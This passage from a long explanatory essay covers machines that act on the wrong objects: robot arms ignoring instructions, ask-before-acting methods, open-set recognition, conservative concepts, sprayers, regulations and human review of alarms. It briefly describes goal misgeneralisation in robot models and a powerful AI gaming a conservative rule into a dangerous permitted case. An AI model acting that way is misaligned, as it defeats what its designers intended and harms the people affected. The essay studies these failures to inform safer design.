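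Jiang and colleagues found that instructions had some effect on the models they tested. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence reduced π0.5's success on the object suite from 98.2% to 64.9%. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the object named in the instruction from the internal activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes were almost always right, so the networks had encoded which object was named, yet the arms usually reached for a different one. A probe cannot show why, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output.

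In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to a cause by blocking connections inside π0.5. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six models they tested almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position, where the other object now stood. By a strict count, π0.5 reached the requested object in 29 of 200 trials.

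Instructions affect movement in π0.5 by at least two routes. In one, the words help the network locate the object in the image, and the image then guides the arm. In the other, the words affect the movement directly. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the route through the image, successful reaches fell from 29 to zero. When they blocked the direct route instead, successful reaches rose to 64. The instruction helped the network find the object but also steered the arm towards the place where the object used to be.

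In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place when the object has not moved, so an ordinary test could not have revealed the conflict. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second while the model ran. In a larger test with moved objects, this raised the rate at which the arm reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

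The two studies have different findings on what π0.5 does when someone requests a different object in an unchanged scene. Jiang and colleagues found that it usually goes for the scene's original target. Zhang and colleagues found that it usually goes to the place where the newly requested object stood in training. The choice of objects may explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues used only five pairs of scene and request, while Jiang and colleagues tried each of the other objects in a scene. The two behaviors also look identical if the original target stands where the requested object stood in training.

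Both habits resemble goal misgeneralisation. The demonstrators picked up the right objects, but the robot learned to take whatever people took in that scene, or to go where the milk used to be. Either rule worked until somebody changed the request or the layout.

Correcting these habits would not solve the receipt problem. The experiments use objects whose names nobody disputes, so a robot could succeed in all of them and still throw away everything on the table that looks like litter.

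### Testing what a robot should leave alone

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can judge which actions would be unsafe. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the benchmark along with "constitutions", which are written rules meant to improve a model's answers. Its questions cover images and written scenarios, some based on real injury reports. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the main score is the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgements of safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes an upgrade, ASIMOV-2.0, with more coverage of rare injuries, generated videos, and tasks involving physical constraints.

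A high score shows that a model can recognise a danger when asked about it, but a robot clearing a table has to notice a pill in a tissue without being asked. The model that answers the questions may also be separate from the one that moves the arm. Even within a single network, probes in Jiang and colleagues' study could identify the correct target while the arm reached for another. An arm can also knock over a cup it never selected while reaching for a receipt.

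The score also combines two kinds of error, so a model that wrongly forbids harmless actions can have the same accuracy as one that wrongly permits dangerous ones. Injury reports are also a poor guide to mistakes with belongings, because losing a receipt, for example, doesn't injure anyone.

Some newer benchmarks test movement. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe scenes with unsafe ones that have the same layout and require the same movements, so a robot that can do one can do the other. Training models only on the safe versions made them better at handling objects but didn't teach them to refuse the unsafe ones, so some dangerous actions became more likely to succeed. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) has 75 simulated tasks, including some with obstacles and a simulated person whose position changes.

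*Inspect Robots* (2026) connects general-purpose language models to robot arms. Its safety test gave six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, four unsafe instructions and recorded how often the models refused. The test is closer to real use than a written question, but four instructions cover very few of the things that can go wrong in a house.

*SafeStage* (2026) describes OopsieVerse, a benchmark that tracks mechanical, heat and liquid damage to simulated objects. A robot that gently drops a receipt into a bin would presumably get a perfect score, because the receipt is undamaged.

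### Robots that ask before acting

A camera can't show whether the owner wants her receipt, but the robot could ask her. Asking about every object would be very annoying, so the robot needs a way to decide when a question is worthwhile. Ren and colleagues proposed one, called KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a list of options with a known error rate.

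1. A language model proposes several possible next actions.
2. The model gives each action a probability of being what the person wants.
3. Beforehand, engineers collect sample situations and label the correct action in each. For every sample, they subtract the probability that the model gave the correct action from 1. A high result means that the model was badly wrong.
4. They choose an acceptable error rate and use the sample results to set a cut-off.
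5. In use, the robot keeps every action whose probability reaches the cut-off. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the engineers have 99 samples and accept an error rate of 10%. They sort the results from smallest to largest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that result is 0.8, the robot keeps any action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 20%. The table applies this cut-off to invented probabilities for the three objects.

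| Object | Throw away | Leave | Something else | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 55% | 35% | 10% | Asks whether to throw it away or leave it |
| Receipt | 85% | 12% | 3% | Throws it away |
| Tissue | 97% | 2% | 1% | Throws it away |

The method guarantees that, in at least 90% of situations, the correct action will be among those that remain, provided that new situations resemble the samples. Because this is an average over all situations, the robot could be wrong about every receipt and still meet the guarantee if receipts make up fewer than one in ten. The engineers could demand a lower error rate, depending on how harmful a mistake would be, but the robot would then ask more questions. The guarantee also depends on whose answers they used as labels. If those people always throw receipts away, the robot will confidently do the same in the home of someone who keeps them.

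KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever action it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removes this assumption. Its system generates ten possible movement sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and describes it in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. After calibration, the robot acts if one outcome remains and asks which is meant if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to help with the movement itself, and engineers can use the correction for further training.

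One of Yuan and colleagues' instructions was "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", which doesn't say whether the user is left-handed. An ordinary model tends to choose the right-hand hole with too much confidence, especially if all ten sequences lead there. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list possible intentions, then estimate how likely each one is and judge the outcomes under each. This works only if the list includes the relevant intention, and a model is more likely to list an obvious possibility, such as left-handedness, than an obscure one, such as a pill hidden in a tissue.

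The researchers calibrated the system on 80 pairs of scene and instruction, half of them ambiguous, and aimed to keep the correct options at least 85% of the time. The system met this target in simulation and in two tasks on a physical arm. Some versions in which the model first reasoned step by step asked for clarification almost every time. In the physical tasks, asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15% over a similar system that never asked. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gain may amount to only three extra successes.

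In one of these tasks, the robot had to put a cup in a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty", and some instructions did not specify which. The robot can resolve this by asking one question, but clearing a real table might require a question about each object, and the owner may stop reading the questions carefully.

Other researchers have tried to resolve vague requests by having the robot search its surroundings. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) describes a robot that responds to "I'm thirsty" by looking for cups or drinks, and reports that the robot planned the task successfully more than 80% of the time. Searching works well when almost any drink will do, but it would not reveal whether the owner wants to keep her receipt.

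Vision-language models do not reliably detect when a command needs clarification. *CLARA* (2026) found that, without specific guidance, they overestimate their understanding of vague commands. Adding clarifying questions produced images that were more consistent and closer to what users wanted. The system's developers have not yet extended it to robots working in real surroundings.

The answer to a robot's question also has to affect what the arm does. If a robot running π0.5 asked "milk or ketchup?" in a scene where it had always picked up ketchup, the reply "milk" might change nothing, since the original instruction often didn't either. Yuan and colleagues' system partly avoids this problem because it uses the reply to choose among predicted outcomes before the arm moves. If every predicted outcome has the robot picking up ketchup, the system can reject them all and request help. This protection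 works only if the predictions and their descriptions are accurate, which is an assumption of the statistical guarantee.

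## How to write a rule that leaves the wrong objects out

Engineers who build a robot that asks before acting must choose an acceptable error rate based on how much harm a mistake would do. Throwing away a receipt the owner needs does more harm than leaving a used tissue on the table. For any machine that must either act on an object or leave it alone, comparing the harm from each kind of mistake gives a threshold for acting.

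### How sure a machine should be before it acts

Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a target, including any damage the target would otherwise have done. Let *C* be the harm of acting on anything else, and *p* the probability that the object is a target. Doing nothing counts as zero. Acting is worthwhile on average if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0,

which means if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

| Harm of a wrong action | Act only if *p* exceeds | Correct actions needed to offset one wrong one |
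|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% | 1 |
| 19 times the benefit | 95% | 19 |
| 99 times the benefit | 99% | 99 |

The Patriot crew's threshold comes from the same formula, and it was low because a missed missile could kill many people. A cat trap used where Tasmanian devils live needs a higher threshold, because killing a devil is worse than missing a cat.

The threshold applies to each object separately. At the packing plant, 32% of the objects heavier than 200 grams are stones, but that share varies greatly by weight.

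| Weight | Stones | Potatoes | Chance that the object is a stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 g or less | 1 | 665 | 0.2% |
| 150–200 g | 4 | 190 | 2% |
| 200–300 g | 15 | 76 | 16% |
| 300–400 g | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Over 400 g | 12 | 2 | 86% |

If removing a potato does as much harm as removing a stone does good, the flap should remove everything over 300 grams. If it does 19 times as much harm, the flap should never move, because even the heaviest objects are less than 95% likely to be stones. The packer then needs a better measurement than weight, or a way to reduce the harm of removing a potato. Dropping rejected objects into a bin for someone to sort, instead of onto the floor, would lower *C* enough for some objects to meet the threshold.

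The formula fails when a worker's hand presses on the scale and the scale reads half a kilogram. The table gives an object of that weight an 86% chance of being a stone, but the true probability for a hand is zero. The value of *C* is also wrong, because the packer calculated it for a potato.

### Confident answers about unfamiliar things

Replacing the scale with a camera and a neural network does not remove this problem. A typical image classifier gives the object a score for each class it was trained on, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 5 for "stone" and 1 for "potato" give 98% for stone. Scores of −5 and −9 also give 98%, although scores that low might mean the object is neither. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* describes how this forces the network to choose one of the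 classes it was trained on.

A classifier can also learn a distinction that nobody intended. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a parable about a network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because it was measuring brightness: all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and the American ones under cloud. The Army needed a classifier that could detect that its training pictures included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and query its users about such cases.

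*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formulates the general problem mathematically. In ordinary classification, every object belongs to a class the system has learned, but in open-set recognition the system also encounters unfamiliar objects and must be able to label them "unknown".

Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to recognise dogs, with frogs and birds as its examples of other things. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, separates dogs from the rest with a flat boundary. Everything on one side counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so the program calls a raccoon a dog. Scheirer's team added a second boundary on the far side of the dogs, so that only objects in the slab between the two boundaries count as dogs.

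They call the space far from the training examples "open space", and they measure how much of it a rule claims. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 wherever the rule labels a point *x* as a target and 0 elsewhere. Let *O* be the open space that the rule labels as target, and *S* a large region that contains both *O* and the training examples of the target. The open space risk is

*R*ₒ(*f*) = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x* over *O* ÷ ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x* over *S*.

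In words, it is the share of the territory labelled "target" that lies far from any example of a target.

The potato sorter's rule uses only weight, so the integrals reduce to lengths on a scale. Suppose the scale reads up to 5,000 grams, the heaviest stone in the test batch weighed 600 grams, and the engineers count anything above 700 grams as unfamiliar. The rule "heavier than 200 grams" covers 4,800 grams, of which 4,300 are open space, so the open space risk is about 90%. Adding an upper limit of 700 grams reduces it to zero. The flap would no longer swing at a toolbox or a person leaning on the belt, but it would also miss any stone heavier than 700 grams.

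A rule that labels very little as target will have a low open space risk and miss most of its targets. Scheirer and colleagues therefore look for the rule that minimises

*R*ₒ(*f*) + *λR*ₑ(*f*),

where *R*ₑ is the error on the training examples and *λ* sets how much weight that error gets. They add that engineers can impose a fixed limit on one kind of error, such as wrong acceptances.

The measure has weaknesses, and its inventors present it as only one possible definition. Someone has to decide what distance from the examples counts as far. Volume also doesn't reflect how often objects turn up in a region. Reducing open space risk protects things that differ greatly from the target in what the machine measures, but it does little for close lookalikes, such as a hand that weighs half a kilogram and so lies well inside the familiar region.

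### How well current methods reject the unfamiliar

Tests with similar-looking objects confirm this. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained networks on some kinds of bird, aircraft and car, then showed them other kinds. The figures below give the chance that a network rates a random image of a kind it was trained on as more familiar than a random image of a new kind. Guessing would score 50%.

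| | Less similar unknowns | More similar unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Aircraft | 84.6% | 77.9% |
| Cars | 90.9% | 81.6% |

These results come from the strongest of the four training methods they tried, plus their own refinement, which changed the figures by at most about one percentage point.

A machine in use needs a cut-off for accepting or rejecting images, and a common test sets it so that the system accepts 95% of familiar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 655 unfamiliar images that had been filed under the wrong class in ImageNet, a standard research collection, such as a Denison barb (a small striped fish) labelled as an electric ray. The best conventional classifier accepted 64.4% of them, and no combination of network and detection method accepted fewer than 51%. The test is deliberately hard, since people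 checking the collection had already accepted these images.

The effect of such a rate depends on how often the machine meets lookalikes. Suppose every familiar object is a target, and 10 objects in 100 are lookalikes as difficult as these. With that best classifier, the machine acts on about 86 of the 90 targets and 6 of the 10 lookalikes. If each wrong action does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the machine does more harm than good overall. With only one lookalike in 100, it does more good than harm even if each wrong action does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

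Results for animals are better, but they depend heavily on the method. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, trained one classifier on African animals and another on Swedish ones, then tested both with species that neither had been trained on, including zebras and giraffes. At the same 95% setting, the best method for the Swedish classifier accepted 8.8% of unknown animals with that classifier but 28.7% with the African one. Another method accepted 58.5% with the Swedish classifier and 18.3% with the African one. A method chosen because it did well in one published test could therefore do much worse with a different classifier.

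These rates overstate the danger for a machine that acts on only one class. A camera trap that mistakes an unfamiliar animal for a familiar one might label it a kangaroo and not fire. But the pictures in such tests are usually clearer and better sorted than those taken through a muddy lens, so errors may be more common in the field.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) came closer to working conditions in *ICONIC-444* by photographing objects as they fell through a prototype industrial sorting machine. Their collection has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly food, with stones, glass and other contaminants as unfamiliar objects. They tested 22 detection methods and concluded that reliable detection was still an unsolved problem, even for objects that look nothing like the food.

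A better network helps. *Open Horizons (2025)* compared several scoring methods on three networks, using the same kind of familiarity score as Bahavan and colleagues. The best result was 65% with ResNet-50, an older image classifier, and 88% with CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures.

Models that match pictures with words have the same problem. A user can name any class, but the model still selects from a list of names. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found that these models often give a listed name to an object whose own name is not on the list. Simply adding more and more names made the models worse both at their task and at rejecting unknown objects. A packer could still usefully add "hand" to the list, but adding every noun in the dictionary would not make the list safe.

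### Giving up some targets on purpose

If a machine cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar objects, its designers can draw the category's boundary closer to the examples they trust. Taylor and colleagues, who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), call the narrower category a conservative concept. In their example, a future manufacturing system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. A simple rule that separates the two groups might also admit a uselessly tiny screwdriver, which the system might then produce because it is cheap to make.

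Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the idea with numbers. If someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to the category they have in mind, and that 4, 14 and 28 do not, at least four rules fit those examples.

| Rule | Numbers from 1 to 30 that it admits |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 15 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
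| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

Yudkowsky wants a rule that is simple but admits as little as possible, so the second or third rule would do. The first admits numbers very unlike the examples, such as −1, and the fourth just lists the examples.

A commenter on the page asked whether this was any different from a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. It is, because all four rules classify the seven examples correctly. None of them has a false positive to penalise, so increasing the penalty would not favour one rule over another. Similarly, a penalty for hitting hands has no effect if the test batch contains no hands.

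The main advantage of a conservative concept is that designers don't have to think of every danger. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system asked to make a burrito. Showing it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin might teach it to avoid that poison, but not ricin or radioactive iodine. If it stays close to the burritos that people approved, all of which happened to be harmless, it has a better chance of avoiding poisons that nobody mentioned.

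A conservative rule could also help the packing plant, but only if the machine had more sensors. Every stone in the test batch was cold, and none was attached to anything beyond the edge of the belt. If the machine measured temperature and outline as well as weight, the rule would exclude a warm object attached to an arm, even though nobody had thought of hands. An engineer who only had to separate stones from potatoes would have seen no reason to measure temperature or outline.

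### Whether a cautious machine is still useful

Each extra condition also excludes some real targets. If each condition passes 95% of stones and the conditions are independent, 20 of them together pass only 36%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which a system accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has scanned and so cannot make another. They are also unsure what a reasonable conservative concept would be, or whether any natural line separates too cautious from not cautious enough.

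How much missed targets matter depends on the machine. A cat trap can miss most passing cats and still do its job, because cats come back. A missile battery may get only one chance at a target, and missing it can kill the battery's crew. A cautious rule helps only if the measurements clearly distinguish at least some targets from everything else. It doesn't help an antipersonnel mine, because weight does not distinguish soldiers from farmers at all.

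This approach also works only if doing nothing is fairly safe. For a self-driving car it isn't, because the car keeps moving unless it brakes. Its designers would have to apply the conservative boundary to the things the car may disregard, so that it ignores only what closely resembles a known harmless object. The car would then brake needlessly more often, which Uber had tried to avoid.

A comment on Arbital makes a different objection, that nobody would have to design the caution separately if a procedure could determine, given enough time, whether something is a burrito. A capable system could then learn which objects would definitely pass and make only those. This is persuasive for stones, because a packer can pick up an object and look at it, but it helps less with "rubbish", because the owner may not have decided whether she needs to keep a receipt.

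Yudkowsky himself worries about a form of specification gaming in which a powerful system, searching for the best way to satisfy a conservative rule, finds a dangerous case that the rule allows. He also suggests having a system flag unusual steps in its plans for a person to check, though he notes that this brings the usual problems of human checking.

Some researchers hope to extend concepts safely instead of restricting them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong discusses how a system that recognises hot dogs should handle a new combination of sausage and bread. For a machine that only needs to recognise stones, refusing to act on an unfamiliar object is easier and usually safer.

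### What a clean record proves

Designers who have narrowed a rule will want to show that it works, and a test without a single wrong action looks convincing. How much it proves depends on the number of trials. If a machine wrongly selects a proportion *r* of non-targets, the probability of *n* clean passes in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, provided that the passes are independent. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

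*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean passes | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |

When *n* is large, 3 divided by *n* gives almost the same answer. Getting the limit down to one in a thousand takes nearly 3,000 passes without an error.

The first and last rows come from trials of the Felixer cat trap. In the fenced paddock, it fired at none of 1,024 non-targets, so its error rate for that mixture of animals and vehicles was probably below 0.29%. The 2019 study recorded only one pass by a western quoll, which the device did not select. A device that selected 95% of western quolls would still produce that result one time in twenty.

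The limit of 0.29% is an average over everything that passed, so it does not apply to any single species. If a species accounts for one pass in a thousand, the machine could select it every time and add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The formula also assumes that passes are independent, but repeated passes by the same animal are not. For anything that never passed, *n* is zero and the test sets no limit.

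### Limits that need no better recognition

The total harm from wrong actions is roughly the product of three numbers:

encounters with non-targets × share of them selected × harm per wrong action.

The expected harm to wrong objects is the product of how many the machine encounters, how likely it is to act on each one, and how much harm each action does. A narrower rule reduces only the likelihood of acting. Halving either of the other two factors does as much good as halving that likelihood, and an engineer can often do it without knowing what the machine will confuse with its target. Restricting where and when the machine operates reduces encounters, and limiting its dose or speed reduces the harm. For instance, halving the speed of a robot arm cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

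Some crop sprayers depend almost entirely on such limits. Their purpose is to spray weedkiller only where there are weeds, instead of over the whole field. One common design, sold under the name WeedSeeker, shines red and near-infrared light at the ground and measures how much comes back. Green leaves absorb most red light and reflect most near-infrared, while soil reflects the two more evenly. Agronomists often combine the readings into an index,

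(*N* − *R*) / (*N* + *R*),

where *N* is the share of near-infrared light reflected and *R* the share of red. A leaf that reflects 50% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red scores 0.82. Dry soil that reflects 30% and 25% scores 0.09. If a sprayer opens its valve above 0.3, say, it will hit nearly every green plant large enough to register.

"Green plant" is too broad a definition of a weed, because wheat is green too. In a field with 150 wheat plants and 5 weeds per square metre, only about 3% of the plants that satisfy the rule are weeds, and the sprayer would destroy the crop. Farmers therefore use these machines on fallow land, which they have left unsown for a season and where almost every green plant is a weed. With the same sensor, *p* rises from about 3% to nearly 100%.

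The time limit matters as much as the place. Once the crop comes up, the rule that was right a week earlier becomes disastrous, even though the sprayer hasn't changed.

If a valve opens a twentieth of a second late on a sprayer travelling at 5 metres a second, the spray can land 25 centimetres past the weed and hit whatever grows there. On bare fallow this wastes chemical, but at the edge of the field it might kill a neighbour's plants. Driving more slowly near the boundary, or switching off the outer nozzles, reduces the risk.

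For plants, unlike animals, the choice of chemical matters more than the dose. Some weedkillers kill broad-leaved plants and leave wheat almost unharmed. A sprayer that treats every green plant as a weed could use one of these on a wheat field without ruining the crop. But it would spray nearly everything, so the sensor would save the farmer nothing.

Before loading any chemical, the farmer can drive over the field with the tank empty and record where the valves open. The Felixer's photo-only mode serves the same purpose. A trial run is the easiest way to collect clean passes. It may also reveal an unexpected lookalike, such as a row of newly planted trees, but it cannot reveal plants that have not yet come up.

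All these limits shift part of the problem from the sensor to whoever sets them. A sprayer confined to fallow land relies on someone choosing the right field on the right day. If a driver loads last year's map, the sprayer will kill this year's wheat without malfunctioning. Field boundaries also don't protect a rare native plant on fallow ground, because it is green like the weeds.

The limits also make the sprayer useless for weeding among growing crops. For that job, manufacturers sell sprayers with cameras that distinguish crops from weeds, which brings back all the difficulties of recognition. Farmers can pair such a camera with a weedkiller that the crop tolerates. The camera then reduces the amount of chemical used, and if the sprayer hits a crop plant by mistake, the plant usually survives.

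### What the standards require

European law requires manufacturers of machinery to take these measures in a set order. They must first remove or reduce a danger through the design itself, then add guards and other protective devices, and only then warn users about any remaining risk. Mower blades that fold away belong to the first step, and advice in the manual to mow only by day belongs to the last. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, keeps this order from earlier law. Manufacturers also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which for a fallow sprayer would surely include driving it into a crop.

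The Regulation adds rules for driverless mobile machines. They must stay inside an enclosed and protected zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a danger, and manufacturers can use both. The detection rule may do little to protect hedgehogs, which are not domestic animals. Manufacturers of sprayers must design them to deposit pesticide on the target area and keep losses elsewhere to a minimum, but meeting that requirement would not ensure that the machine chose the right plant.

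ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard, sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. When they find a gap in the specification, they can rewrite the rule, improve the sensors, or restrict the roads and weather in which the system operates. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, keeping them away from likely floods before it had a permanent remedy.

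Neither ISO 21448 nor the Machinery Regulation sets a general maximum for wrong actions, so the manufacturer has to decide what is acceptable and defend that decision. However, the Regulation requires an outside body to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this covers a network that stops learning before the machine is sold. The requirement also applies only to safety functions, so it could cover a camera used to stop a mower in front of a child, but presumably not one used to choose which plants a sprayer kills.

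## What human review catches and what it misses

Even a well-written rule with sensible limits will sometimes select the wrong object, so manufacturers and governments often promise human review, in which a person checks a particular action before the machine carries it out. People can also approve the rule before anyone switches the machine on, or inspect the record of what it did.

### Before, during and after the action

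Someone who reviews a rule before the machine uses it can catch a specification error, because the error is in the written rule. At the packing plant, she could ask what else over 200 grams might turn up on the belt, though she will miss any such object that doesn't occur to her. She can't catch a recognition error, because it happens only when the machine measures a particular object.

A person who reviews each action can catch both kinds of error if she has enough time and can tell that the object is wrong. But most machines require her approval only after they have selected an object, so she never sees the targets they missed.

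Inspecting a machine's record after it has acted cannot prevent the first injury, but it can reveal a pattern. The Felixer's beam logs, for instance, showed that a rock was blocking one of its beams. The record has to include objects the machine left alone, or the only errors an inspector can find will be false positives. Camera-only trials let people inspect a record before the machine can do harm.

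Some machines act too fast for anyone to review each action. A cat would have walked past a Felixer before anyone could approve the shot. There can also be too many actions to review. If a belt carries 20 objects a second and a check takes two seconds, the plant needs 40 reviewers. Checking only the 14% of objects that the potato sorter selects would still take six reviewers, and the belt would have to be long enough to give them time. For such machines, people can approve the rule, inspect the record and press a stop button, which prevents the next wrong action but not the current one.

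### The Moon over Greenland

In autumn 1960, the US Air Force began operating a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles flying towards North America. Its radars swept the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. When an object crossed them, a computer estimated its path and predicted where it would land. The station sent its warnings to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado.

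On 5 October, a few days after the station started work, the Moon rose through the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history, this set off a level-five alarm, the highest at the time. Radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so the computer presumably matched the echo to a later pulse and calculated a much shorter distance.

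NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer had predicted no impact points. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same reason. The rule for raising the alarm evidently did not require a predicted impact, but the staff knew that a real attack should produce one. The 20 minutes between the beams was another clue, since planners expected a missile's whole flight to last only 33 to 46 minutes. Neither history records whether anyone used this clue.

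Other accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, and that sources disagree on whether the staff stayed calm or came close to panic. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a senior NORAD officer named Slemon asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, and called off the alert when he heard that Khrushchev was in New York. Neither declassified history mentions this exchange. If it happened, it would be a good example of what a human reviewer can add, because no radar rule could have included Khrushchev's location.

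Wright points out that nobody had considered this problem when designing the system. Ray's summary of the Air Force's 1957 requirements includes rejecting false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but does not mention the Moon. To save money, the Air Force had also opened Thule without the tracking radars that were supposed to reduce false alarms.

Engineers soon found a way to keep the Moon's echoes out of the computer. Then test equipment and vehicles near the antennas set off false alarms, followed by satellites and their debris. By July 1961, the engineers had dealt with all of these too, adding exceptions as the record showed they were needed. But in October 1979, another radar, in Oregon, registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

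### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow where officers checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The satellites monitored American missile fields for infrared light from the hot exhaust of rising missiles. An alarm went off for one launch, then for four more.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), Forden, Podvig and Postol think the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Soviet designers had chosen a viewing angle that grazed the edge of the Earth so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the equinox, however, the Sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensor. If this explanation is right, the sensor correctly detected a bright infrared source where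 missiles might be launched, and the fault was in the rule, because a sunlit cloud satisfied it.

Petrov believed that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, so an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that he doubted the satellite system, and that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He drew on all three considerations, none of which was part of the satellite's rule.

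His main argument was also a rule, and it would have led him to dismiss a real attack if the United States had fired five missiles by accident or as a limited strike. The radar was better evidence because it should have detected missiles however few were fired. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a very different view the following year, so that reflections could not affect both views at once.

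It is unclear how close the alarm came to causing a war. The warnings may have gone automatically to the Soviet General Staff, and Forden and colleagues do not know who could have ordered a launch. Petrov took no action, and he later said that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment. An officer who expects to be blamed in this way has a reason to accept the machine's next warning.

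Neither case shows how well people review such alarms in general. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time.

### Experiments with aircraft and advice

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine automation bias. The opposite, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is algorithm aversion.

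*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by comparing its features with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and they randomized whether the advice was correct.

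Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right about half the time, so it would have contradicted them about half the time. Assuming that hardly anyone abandoned an answer the adviser agreed with, participants changed their answers in roughly 46% of disagreements. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those with some background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

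Switching is an imperfect measure of over-trust because it includes changing a wrong answer to a right one. The task was also very hard. Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing can reasonably follow a well-tested adviser.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In rounds with AI advice where the visible features were enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0% of the time.

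Those percentages understate the problem because their totals appear to include rounds with correct advice. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others. These rates still include participants who had already answered incorrectly, whom bad advice could not mislead. If people were as accurate as they were during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the others), about one in nine cadets who had the right answer gave it up, compared with about one in three of the others.

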